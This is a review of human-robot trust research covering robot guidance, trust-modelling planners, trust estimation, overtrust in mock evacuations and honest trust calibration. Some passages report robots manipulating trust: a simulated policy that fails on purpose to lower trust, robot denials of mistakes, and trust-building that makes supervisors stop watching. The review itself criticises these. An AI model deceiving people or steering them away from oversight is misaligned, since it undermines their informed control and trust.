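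Trust was highest with one-way adaptation, but not significantly higher than with mutual adaptation. Guiding people could still reduce trust, because the groups were small and the researchers did not repeat the non-inferiority test they had used in the table study. The standard error for the mutual-adaptation group was 0.18, and if ratings in the one-way group varied about as much, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

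Later work gives some reason to expect that guiding people will reduce their trust. In the user study in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), people worked with a robot that learned about them and adapted to them, one that learned without adapting, and one that did not learn. They trusted the adaptive robot most, agreed with it more often, and said they would be more willing to rely on it. People seem to like robots that adapt to them, and a guiding robot does this only when its first attempt to guide them fails.

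The "better" bottle was better only by the researchers' definition. The two bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the robot was programmed to prefer whichever one the participant did not choose at first, so every participant began by disagreeing with it. Nikolaidis and colleagues meant this preference to stand in for cases where one bottle is heavier or harder for the robot to grasp. But participants never saw the task go better when they switched or worse when they refused. A robot might find people easier to guide over time if they could see that its advice helped, and it might quickly lose the trust that these experiments measured if its advice was wrong.

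### Does more trust make people easier to guide?

Yielding might also make people more willing to follow the robot next time, if getting their own way increases their trust in it. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected this and tested it with 43 new online participants. Each person carried the simulated table with the guiding robot four times, in two parts of two trials. Between the parts, the researchers reset HERB's estimate of the person's adaptability, so it tried again to lead everyone to Goal A. Before starting and after each trial, participants rated HERB's trustworthiness and their own confidence in completing the task.

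In the first part, 47% of participants switched to Goal A. People who rated their trust in HERB higher before starting were more likely to switch (p = 0.010), as were those who rated their self-confidence lower (p = 0.008). If the reported coefficients describe the effect of one point on the five-point scale, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of switching by about 4.6, and each extra point of self-confidence divided them by about 5. The researchers' statistical model used both ratings and correctly classified 74% of participants, compared with 53% for guessing that nobody would switch.

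These are correlations, because the researchers did not try to raise or lower anyone's trust or confidence. An easy-going person might rate an unfamiliar robot highly and also go along with it, without the first causing the second.

Trust then rose as predicted among the people who had refused to switch (p < 0.001), but only 3 of the 23 (13%) switched in the second part. Everyone who had switched in the first part went to Goal A again. Overall, the share at Goal A rose from 47% to 53%, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.518).

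Nikolaidis and colleagues' explanation is that these people had already finished the task their own way and expected the same moves to work again. Their self-confidence had also risen (p = 0.033), and confident people had been less likely to switch in the first place. By yielding, the robot may have raised both people's trust, which made them more willing to be guided, and their confidence, which made them less willing.

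It also matters what people had come to trust HERB to do. By the time they gave their higher ratings, they had watched it give way. Someone in that position could sincerely call HERB trustworthy because it does what they want, and still see no reason to follow its lead on which way to turn a table. (There was also no comparison robot in this experiment, so some of the increase may simply reflect familiarity.)

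Nikolaidis and colleagues propose a follow-up that would lower people's self-confidence, for instance by explaining the task less fully or by making it fail. This could show whether confidence causes people to refuse the robot's guidance. Doing the same outside an experiment would be hard to defend, since people would follow the robot only because someone had deliberately left them unsure of themselves.

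### What people learn when the robot gives way

The last experiment in the series tested whether people who hold out in one task also hold out in another. In the second task, a person and HERB approach each other in a hallway, and if they end up on the same side, one of them has to move over. Participants said which side they preferred, and the researchers gave HERB the goal of taking the same side.

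Nikolaidis and colleagues first ran the hallway task on its own with 65 people, and 48% switched sides to let HERB through. The guiding robot had similar results in their other experiments, including a later version of the table task in Nikolaidis's thesis, where 60% switched without the robot saying anything. The agreement is encouraging, but all these figures come from one group of researchers using much the same design.

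Another 58 participants then carried the table twice before crossing the hallway. Of those who had held out against HERB with the table, 79% held out again in the hallway, while only half of those who had switched did so again. Behavior in the first task weakly predicted behavior in the second (p = 0.021), explaining about 12% of the variation.

When the researchers asked participants why they had or had not kept to their preferred side, some said they had expected the robot to adapt, which suggests that stubbornness alone doesn't explain why people held out. "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground," one wrote. Another had learned from the table task that HERB "would eventually figure it out" and move. Everyone who held out in the first task had seen the robot give way, and Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that a large majority expected it to do so again.

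In the hallway task, people who had switched in the table task did so about as often (50%) as people who did only the hallway task (48%), while those who had held out switched far less often (21%). If people differed only in stubbornness and learned nothing from the first task, the first group should have switched more often than 48% and the second less often. If about half of the 58 had switched in the table task, as in the earlier experiments, the overall rate in the hallway would have fallen to around 36%, which suggests that the first task made some people less willing to switch. This evidence is tentative because the researchers recruited the two samples separately and a gap of this size could be due to chance.

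Some people who refused to adapt also had a good reason. Among those who had followed HERB with the table but refused in the hallway, 29% said that they were on the correct side, because people should walk on the right, and that they knew HERB would eventually move. Under the usual social rule, HERB was on the wrong side, but its program would have counted these people as less adaptable, as with the partner who saw the loose cable.

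This is a problem for any policy that yields to stubborn people. Contrary to the bounded-memory model, these participants remembered a different task, and those memories made them harder to guide. Yielding helps in the present task, but it also rewards the person for refusing. The planner leaves out this effect because its reward stops when the table reaches the door.

Giving the robot a longer memory would not solve this on its own. The researchers had reset HERB's belief before the hallway task, so it treated each person as a stranger. Only 21% of the people who had held out before switched at any point in the hallway, so the chance that one of them would switch at the first disagreement was at most 21%. Even 21% is barely above the threshold for insisting in the earlier worked example. If HERB had remembered these people, it would hardly have tried before giving way, which would have confirmed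 what they had learned.

Nikolaidis and colleagues suspected that people adapt less as they come to see the robot as more adaptable, but left this for later work to test. In 2026, Mun and colleagues built a similar assumption into their model of drivers. Their autonomous car continually estimates how defensive the other driver thinks it is, and predicts that a driver who sees it as defensive will push ahead. Designers could discourage people from exploiting a robot this way by making it hold out longer before yielding, but the fixed robots in these experiments earned less trust. Making it harder to predict when the robot will yield may also reduce trust, since the unpredictable car in Mun and colleagues' study received low trust ratings.

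## Planning with trust as a hidden quantity

HERB's planner estimated whether its partner would switch, and trust rose or fell as a side effect. The trust-POMDP, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018 and extended in 2020, instead treats the person's trust as the hidden state. The robot estimates trust from what the person does, predicts how each of its own actions would change it, and chooses its actions accordingly.

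The table-clearing task requires less of the person than carrying a table with HERB did, because the person doesn't have to learn a new way of working. The robot reaches for one of three water bottles, a can of fish or a wine glass. The person sees which object it is going for and either stays put or takes the object. An object that the person takes earns nothing, so the team does best if the person leaves a capable robot alone.

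### How trust rises and falls

A person's choice might depend on everything that has happened so far, and there are too many possible histories for a planner to consider. The bounded-memory model keeps only the last few steps. Chen and colleagues replace the whole history with a single number, θ, which stands for trust on a scale from 1 to 7. They assume that two people with the same θ behave alike in the same situation, even if one has watched the robot for an hour and the other has just met it.

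After each object, θ changes according to the outcome. There are nine outcomes, because with each of the three kinds of object the robot can succeed, the robot can fail, or the person can intervene. The new level of trust, θ′, follows a normal distribution:

θ′ ~ N(m·θ + c, σ²)

Each outcome has its own slope m, intercept c and spread σ. Suppose, as an invented example, that success has m = 0.8 and c = 1.6. Trust of 2 would then rise to 3.2 on average, while trust of 6 would rise only to 6.4. If failure has m = 0.7 and c = 0.3, trust would fall on average from 6 to 4.5 and from 2 to 1.7.

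To fit the real values, the researchers needed people to report their trust as it changed. They recruited 231 people online and kept usable data from 222. For each of the five objects, participants watched a video of the robot reaching for it, chose whether to intervene, saw the result, and answered Muir's four questions. The robot took the objects in one of a few orders chosen by the researchers in half the trials, and in a random order in the rest. It always succeeded in one session of data collection and often failed in the other.

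The model treats the average of the four answers as a noisy measurement of θ. Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficients by Bayesian inference and converted them into a table of probabilities for moving between the seven levels. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed the same or fell slightly when the person intervened. People who trusted the robot more lost more trust when it failed, and people who trusted it less gained more when it succeeded.

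### From trust to stepping in

The other half of the model links trust to behaviour. The person has some estimate q of the robot's chance of handling an object, and q depends on trust:

q = S(u·θ + v)

Here S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and u and v differ from object to object. The person then weighs up the points. If r⁺ is the reward when the robot succeeds and r⁻ the reward when it fails, the probability of staying put is

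P(stay) = S(q·r⁺ + (1 − q)·r⁻)

Stepping in earns 0, which gives the break-even values of q mentioned earlier: 0.75 for the glass (+3 or −9) and 0.67 for the can (+2 or −4). A dropped bottle costs nothing, because it is sealed and the person can pick it up. For a bottle (+1 or 0), any chance of success is therefore enough. The function S blurs these cut-offs, so that people near a threshold could go either way:

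| Person's estimate of the robot's chance | Stays put for a bottle | Stays put for the can | Stays put for the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| 100% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Trust matters far more for the glass than for the bottles, where it makes little difference, so a robot meant to maximize points should start with the bottles.

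The formula also implies that someone certain that the robot would succeed would still take 27% of the bottles but only 5% of the glasses, because a bottle is worth fewer points. Overall, participants intervened most often for the glass and least often for the bottles, so the formula may be wrong about people who trust the robot strongly.

Chen and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one in which q never changes. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model makes the choices people actually made, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without (closer to zero is better). The choices were thus about 20 times more probable under the model with trust, but that model has at least three more parameters to fit. The Akaike criterion, a common rule of thumb, deducts one point of log-likelihood per parameter, which would remove almost all of the gain. Both models fit poorly, which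 Chen and colleagues attribute to large differences between people. The data therefore only slightly support the idea that changes in trust drive people's choices.

### Why the robot starts with the bottles

The robot cannot see θ, so it keeps a belief over the seven levels. Once the person has acted (h) and the outcome (e) is known, the belief becomes

b′(θ′) = η · Σ p(θ′ | θ, e) · π(h | x, a, θ) · b(θ)

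The sum runs over the previous trust levels. The term π comes from the decision model and reweights those levels according to what the person did. The term p comes from the trust dynamics and shifts the belief toward higher or lower trust according to the outcome.

Some objects reveal more about trust than others. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to two kinds of person, one who puts the robot's chance of success at 50% and one who puts it at 90%. If the person stays put while the robot reaches for a bottle, the probability that they are the trusting kind rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. If they stay put for the can, it rises to 0.75, and for the glass, to 0.95. Reaching for the glass is the best test of trust, but a wary person will probably intervene, and the team then loses the three points.

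The order in which the robot clears the objects can change the team's score. In a simplified case, a person who cares only about points starts with q = 0.65 for every object, each success adds 0.05, and interventions leave q unchanged. If the robot reaches for the glass first, the person takes it and then the can, so the robot clears only the three bottles and the team scores 3. If it starts with the bottles, q reaches 0.80 before the robot tries the can, so the person lets it clear everything and the team scores 8.

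Chen and colleagues computed the full policy with SARSOP, the solver that also planned HERB's moves. Each extra object quadruples the number of states, and they reported that the solver could handle at most about nine objects.

### The two main experiments

Both experiments compared the trust-POMDP robot with a "myopic" one, which assumed that people's view of its chances of success never changes. The myopic robot took the objects in descending order of value, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot took the bottles first and the glass last. Participants answered Muir's questions again, but the robot didn't use their answers.

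| | Online, with videos | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Advantage in team reward | d = 0.4 (p = 0.006) | d = 1.5 (p = 0.004) |
| Fall in interventions, can | 54% | 100% |
| Fall in interventions, glass | 31% | 71% |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the trust-POMDP group would outscore one from the myopic group about 61% of the time online and 86% of the time with the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that the online effect was smaller because some participants paid little attention and all only watched videos.

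The percentages for the real robot look more precise than they are. With ten people in each group and one glass per person, a 71% fall in interventions must mean two instead of seven. That difference alone has a p-value of about 0.07. The true effect on team reward is plausibly between about 0.5 and 2.5 standard deviations. The online study is safer evidence on whether the order helps, and it found a moderate benefit.

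Participants' trust followed similar paths with both robots, even though the trust-POMDP robot completed more objects. If every success added the same amount of trust, that robot should have gained more. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that early successes count for more. People who let the myopic robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust from seeing it succeed, which made up for the others who had stepped in. The trust-POMDP robot's extra reward therefore came from the order of its actions, which gave trust time to grow before the robot reached for the glass, even though trust ended up no higher overall.

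They then refitted the trust dynamics to the real-robot data, with separate coefficients for the first two steps and the last three. The new policy moved the can second instead of fourth, because succeeding with it early would raise trust more. They illustrated this policy with a sample run but did not test it on people.

Neither experiment shows that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust, because neither compared it with a robot that always clears the easiest objects first. Such a robot would have cleared the table in much the same order. A planner that estimates trust could do better by going straight for the glass with people who already trust it, but this advantage has not been tested.

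The robot also never failed in either experiment. Every intervention was a mistake, so raising trust could only help. If the robot often broke glasses, the same persuasive sequence of bottles would lead people to leave it alone at the worst moment. (Chen and colleagues simulated such a robot, and its best policy sometimes included failing on purpose to lower trust.)

They also acknowledge that the model has one trust score for all objects and one set of coefficients for everybody, and that fitting it requires a questionnaire after every action, which would be tedious in a longer task.

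### A robot that can fail and ask for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, tested a similar planner on a robot that sometimes fails. A simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person watches through camera feeds. For each object, the robot either tries to collect it or asks the person to steer its arm with a joystick. The person can interrupt an attempt. A success earns 3 points, asking for help earns 1, an interruption earns 0 and a failure loses 4. The robot succeeds 97% of the time when the way to the object is clear and 75% when there are obstacles.

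Their model has only two levels of trust, high and low. They fitted it to the choices of 33 students, without using survey answers. When obstacles made the job hard, students with high trust left the robot alone with probability 0.94, compared with 0.43 for students with low trust.

Their results suggest that the advice to start with the bottles does not always apply. In their model, a success with an easy object never raised low trust to high, while a success with a hard one did so with probability 0.64. The second estimate is uncertain (standard error 0.27), but the difference is large. These results may not contradict Chen and colleagues' findings, because the two groups had different reasons for being wary. Chen and colleagues' participants were meeting an unfamiliar robot. Most of the students probably started with high trust, so when their trust was low, something had usually gone wrong.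 Easy successes might build trust in people who are new to the robot but not restore it in people who have just seen it fail.

Asking for help with a hard object also seemed to repair trust, with probability 0.13. The standard error was 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The best policy under this model is to attempt every easy object, and to attempt a hard one only if the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. A robot could find that threshold without planning ahead. If the person leaves it alone, an attempt at a hard object earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, while asking always earns 1 point. An attempt is therefore better only if the person will leave the robot alone with probability above 0.8. That probability is 0.94 when trust is high and 0.43 when it is low, so the weighted average reaches 0.8 when the probability of high trust is 0.73. In this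 task, estimating trust helps because it lets the robot predict the next interruption, and building trust for later seems to have added little.

Another 18 people worked with both this robot and one that never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). They also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot, with average scores of 50.7 versus 44.9 (p = 0.034). Some of the gain in points may have come just from asking for help, since the researchers estimate that a robot that did not model trust but asked for help with every hard object would earn around 76 points.

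### Doing what the person expects first

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2021) applies a similar idea to plans that look wrong to the person. The robot works for a supervisor who understands the task differently, for example because their map is out of date. The robot's most efficient plan may therefore look like a mistake, and a supervisor who sees it may stop the robot. The robot can instead follow an "explicable" plan, which matches what the supervisor expects but is usually less efficient. The robot can also make a plan explicable by explaining the reasons for it.

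The planner has two layers. The lower layer finds the plans for each task. The upper layer is a Markov decision process whose states are levels of trust, and it selects which kind of plan to use at each trust level. Trust isn't hidden in this model, because the robot can ask the supervisor about it.

An explicable plan always raises trust by one level, until it reaches the top. The effect of a surprising plan depends on whether the supervisor is watching. If they watch with probability ω at the current level, then trust

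- rises one level with probability 1 − ω, because the supervisor looked away and later found the job done,
- stays the same with probability ω·P, and
- falls one level with probability ω·(1 − P).

P increases as the plan gets closer to what the supervisor expected. A surprising plan carries little penalty if nobody is watching. If someone is watching, the robot is penalized for the steps it took before they stopped it and for not finishing.

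Zahedi and colleagues tried several settings with four levels of trust. In most of them, the best policy was to use explicable plans at the lower two levels and the most efficient plans at the upper two. They later estimated ω from how often supervisors watched the robot, which was in 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of rounds from the lowest trust level to the highest. These estimates led to the same policy.

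In a test of the trust-aware robot, 79 people, mostly students, each supervised a robot for ten rounds as it moved around a simulated office. In each round, a participant could watch the robot or label pictures for 100 extra points. Participants lost 200 points if the robot failed to reach its goal. On the participants' map, the robot's most efficient route looked impossible or needlessly long. One group had the trust-aware robot. The other three groups had robots that always used the explicable plan, always used the most efficient plan, or chose between the two at random.

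The total cost, including the time participants spent watching, averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the always-explicable one. Most of the gap comes from one task. The participant's current trust determined the robot's task, and in the task for the highest trust level, the explicable plan had a cost of 500, compared with 19 for the lowest-cost plan. In the other three tasks, the explicable plan's cost was at most about twice the lowest.

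Leave out the cost of watching, and suppose that trust starts at the bottom and rises one level per round until it reaches the top. Ten rounds would then cost 161 with the trust-aware policy and 3,537 with explicable plans throughout. If the explicable plan in the last task had cost twice as much as the cheapest, like those in two of the other tasks, the second total would have been 303. That is still a clear saving, but the ratio falls from more than twenty to less than two. (The reported t-statistic of 9.63 also looks too high. The published averages and standard deviations suggest a value of about 3.)

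The results for trust are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one (p = 0.032) and 0.39 with the one that always took the most efficient route (p < 0.001). Trust grew fastest with the always-explicable robot, but not significantly faster than with the trust-aware one. The researchers left out participants who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because these people had hardly seen how the robot behaved. But some of them may have trusted the robot enough not to watch, which is what the policy relies on.

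In this model, much of the benefit of high trust comes from the supervisor no longer watching. The supervisor may never find out that the robot took a strange route, let alone why it was better. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, so nothing goes wrong when nobody is watching. They acknowledge that this won't always hold, and suggest a large penalty for unwatched failures so that the robot does not build more trust than it deserves.

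The experiments with HERB also suggest a limit to building trust first and guiding later. People who had moved the table their own way trusted HERB more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched when it tried to guide them again. Trust may be enough for a supervisor, who only has to leave the robot alone, but not for HERB's partner, who had to give up a method that had just worked.

### Estimating trust during a task

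Asking people about their trust after every action is impractical in most jobs, so researchers have tried to estimate it during the work, for example from the choices people make anyway. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a robot while doing a tracking task on a screen. The robot estimated their trust from whether they relied on it or intervened, and their engagement from how well they tracked. It used both estimates to decide when to ask for help. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and people interrupted it 16 times in total, compared with 23. This is direct evidence that a robot can use a running estimate of trust to plan, although the comparison again doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the estimate and how much from asking for help at all.

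*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) estimates people's trust in a robot from their choices in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 rounds, participants either sent the robot to deliver medicine by itself or drove it there themselves. The researchers fitted a model to the choices of 16 people, treating trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. The model's estimates rose along with the trust that people reported on a ten-point scale. The same people supplied the data for fitting and for checking, so we don't know how well the model would work on someone new.

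The model also estimated how trust changed when the robot failed and then gave one of several messages. High trust stayed high with probability 0.88 if the robot denied making a mistake, 0.83 after a short explanation, 0.74 after a long one and 0.67 after an apology with a promise. Only the long explanation had much chance of restoring low trust, and that chance was just 0.10. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that dishonestly shift the blame.

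High trust was not necessarily good for the participants in this study. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, earning 50 points for a success and losing 100 for a failure, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, compared with 30 for driving it by hand. On points alone, people with "high trust" were usually making the worse choice, though driving also took effort. The robot therefore can't decide whether to raise or lower trust from an accurate estimate alone. It needs to compare that estimate with its own ability.

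Other methods predict trust from the robot's record. The 2020 paper *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* uses two running totals, one for good experiences and one for bad, and estimates trust as the good total divided by the sum of both. If both totals are 2, trust is 0.5. A success that adds 1 to the good total raises trust to 0.6, while a failure that adds 2 to the bad total lowers it to 0.33. Once both totals have reached 20, the same success raises trust only to 0.51, so the estimate changes less as experience accumulates. The model fits the amounts added for successes and failures to each person, which avoids Chen and colleagues' assumption that everyone reacts alike.

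A model of this kind normally updates its trust estimate only when a task ends. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) instead updates it at every moment, using a continuous score for how well the robot is moving. The estimate could fall when the arm rushed towards an obstacle, before anything had gone wrong. Over five test rounds, the estimate differed from reported trust by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a version that counted only successes and failures. The study had only one participant. He reported his trust only at the end of each round, so the study could not check the moment-by-moment changes that the method was designed to track.

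People's movements and reactions can also provide evidence of trust. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had 14 people hold a beaker while a robot arm poured what they had been told was a hazardous chemical. After each round, participants said which of two arm movements they trusted more. A program predicted their answers with 84% accuracy from measurements such as reaction time, attention and how far people moved. That figure may be too high because the researchers added 630 artificial examples to 210 real ones, and their description suggests they did so before setting aside the test data.

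The same sign could also mean opposite things in different people. One participant paid more attention to the task when they trusted the robot more, and another did so when they trusted it less. A robot that had learned the average pattern would misread at least one of them, so it would need time to learn each person's pattern.

*PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses these differences by combining signals from the heart, skin and muscles with a measure of how well the collaboration is going. The researchers varied the difficulty of a construction task to induce different levels of trust, and the combination improved their predictions. However, harder work can itself change heart rate and muscle activity, so such a program could be detecting effort as well as trust. *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (Green and Iqbal, 2025) adds signals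 from the eyes and face. *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* (Robinson and Ahmad, 2026) refines a mathematical model meant to track trust in real time as people work with a robot repeatedly.

Neither Campagna and colleagues nor Dagdanov and colleagues have yet used their trust estimates to steer a robot. A designer can also include trust in a plan without estimating it. Mun and colleagues penalized their autonomous car for erratic driving, on the theory that people trust a car whose behavior they can predict, and used an adjustable weight to balance that penalty against the car's influence over other drivers. The car does not estimate how much any particular driver trusts it.

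## When trust is too high, or becomes the robot's target

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the table-clearing robot never dropped anything. In practice robots do fail, and a person who trusts one too much may leave it alone or follow it when it is making a mistake.

### Following a robot that has just been wrong

The best-known evidence comes from a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 people to a room, and it guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot, labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", took people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before finding the right one. While participants sat reading in the room, smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the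 back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

In further runs, the researchers made the robot's faults more obvious. Sometimes it stopped on the way and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Sometimes it pointed during the alarm to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 11 followers out of 16, so most people followed the robot despite these faults.

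The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. A more mundane possibility is that the volunteers, mostly college students taking part in a study, didn't believe the fire was real and so saw no risk in following the robot.

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, exposed 112 unsuspecting people to a smoke alarm and had robots offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed the robots. This confirms that people follow robots during an alarm, but it is weaker evidence of over-trust, because a distant exit may well be the safe one.

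Other results limit this finding. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two computer mazes and asked before each whether they wanted a guide robot. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. Reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance, and people who reported trust were much more likely to use the robot (a correlation of 0.745).

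A bad robot lost its followers in the maze but kept them in the smoke. The maze was only a simulation, but that may not fully explain the difference. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality and found that people chose exits, and trusted the robot, much as they had in the real building, although a maze in a web browser is much less vivid than virtual reality. The decisions also differed, because people in the maze decided in advance whether to have a guide, while people in the smoke met a robot that was already pointing. Someone who would turn the robot down if asked might still follow it once it acts.

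In a simulated emergency in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), the robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated evacuees went the other. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

Outside emergencies, the evidence is mixed. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) showed 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot tells its user to take some medicine at 4 pm, although the user remembers 5 pm. Of those who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's. In half of the videos, the robot backed up its claim with detailed system records. These made people far more likely to suspect that someone else had changed the schedule (35%, against 5%), but the share who obeyed the robot fell only from 73% to 63%, a difference that could be due to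 chance. Nobody could know that the robot was wrong, and a stored schedule is often more reliable than memory. More worryingly, people often followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference.

In *Perception is Only Real When Shared* (2022), participants could see a brick of the highest possible value, and the robot pointed to one they couldn't see. About 30% followed the robot's suggestion instead of taking the brick they could see, perhaps partly out of kindness to the robot. Over-trust is common enough to plan for, but a robot's policy shouldn't be built on the assumption that any particular person will over-trust it.

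### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues addressed this by letting the planner lower trust as well as raise it. They simulated a robot that breaks the wine glass in nine attempts out of ten. If the person doesn't intervene when the robot reaches for the glass, the team scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points. If the person takes the glass, the team scores 0, so the robot does better when the person steps in.

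A robot that cannot fail on purpose goes for the glass first, because people start out wary and are most likely to stop it then. Chen and colleagues next allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The best policy changed:

1. The robot reaches for the can, to test how much the person trusts it.
2. If the person takes the can, trust is already low. The robot has no need to lower it further and goes for the glass at the third step.
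3. If the person stays put, trust is probably high. The robot fails on the bottles on purpose and leaves the glass until last, by which time the person will probably step in.

The cut in the bottle reward makes failing on the bottles worthwhile at a smaller effect on the person's behavior. If the robot would otherwise clear all three bottles, failing on them loses 0.9 points. This is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the person leaving the glass to the robot by about 12 percentage points (0.9 / 7.8). With bottles worth 1 point each, the chance would have to fall by 38 percentage points.

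Across 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for a policy that maximised trust. With so many runs the difference is statistically reliable, but it is small (d = 0.1), equivalent to saving one glass in about 26 runs. Chen and colleagues did not test the policy on people.

Both averages are below zero, even though the person can always prevent the only serious accident. This is because the robot has to reach for every object until the table is clear, so it cannot leave the glass to the person. If it could, and if it handled the can and the bottles reliably, the glass would score 0 and the total could never be negative. The case for deliberate failure therefore depends heavily on this missing option. Chen and colleagues explain that their arm could not speak, but a robot can leave the glass alone without speaking.

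It is also unclear whether failing would work. The plan depends on people stopping the robot from taking the glass after they watch it drop bottles. In the mock fire, people watched the robot make mistakes and followed it anyway. Studies of handling errors have also found mixed results on whether errors lower trust, which is the plan's first step. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (2025) reports that trust fell significantly after a worn robot made grasping errors. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), trust fell during a block of error-free trials and rose after a failure.

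In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times, each time by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Trust fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied. A robot that drops one bottle after another is repeating the same failure, so the second and third drops may lower trust less than the planner predicts.

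If it does work, the person avoids a broken glass, as they probably would have wanted, but now falsely believes that the robot can't handle bottles. The model has one trust score for everything, so it can make people wary about the glass only by making them wary in general. The next day the person may clear the bottles themselves unnecessarily, and the reward doesn't count that wasted effort because the task has ended.

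Another problem with the model is that Chen and colleagues assume people do not expect a robot to deceive them, and that trust depends mainly on how able the robot seems. They learned how trust responds to failure from participants who had no reason to think a failure was staged. Someone who discovers that the robot dropped bottles on purpose to influence their behavior has a new reason for distrust, unrelated to the robot's ability, and the planner can't predict what that person will do.

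### Honest ways to lower trust

Chen and colleagues argue that telling people the robot's limits is not enough, because they stop listening. Tesla, for example, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but a driver whose autopilot has performed well for thousands of miles may ignore the warning, because trust comes from experience rather than from what people are told.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) supports half of this reply. In its experiment, 116 participants inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the images themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather, when the images were meant to be clear enough for people to get more than 75% right. A gauge on the screen showed the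 drone's reliability throughout, but participants who over-trusted the drone and had only the gauge to go by continued to over-trust it.

A cue at the right moment helped. Okamura and Yamada define over-trust as a person thinking the machine is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. A program can't observe that belief directly, but it can infer it when the person chooses the automatic inspection. When someone chose it in bad weather, and had done the same at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, the program showed a warning sign, played a falling tone, displayed a short message or gave the drone worried cartoon eyes. Each person got only one kind of cue. The cues changed people's choices, and one of the cue groups became significantly better at telling potholes from sound road than the group without cues. People do ignore a standing notice, but that is a poor reason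 to deceive them when a timely notice works.

Showing uncertainty seems to follow the same pattern. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft made more accurate decisions when the system kept updating its confidence than when it gave one overall figure for reliability. Even an accurate overall figure doesn't help a pilot decide what to do about the ice on the wings now.

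A machine can go further than warning people by stopping to ask for help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a program that labels pictures. Both were right 80% of the time and asked for help when their confidence was low. The first used the usual measure of confidence, which is often high for wrong answers, while the second had learned to recognise its own likely mistakes. In the first round, people reported about 34% more trust in the second version. Across both rounds, people using the second version relied on it at the wrong times less often, and team performance was about 5% higher. Only eight people took part in each round, and the machine was not a robot. Still, the result fits the finding that the grocery-shelf robot that asked for help with hard objects was trusted more than one that never asked.

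These people trusted the machine more overall but relied on it less where it was weak. A robot can't achieve both by dropping bottles to protect a glass.

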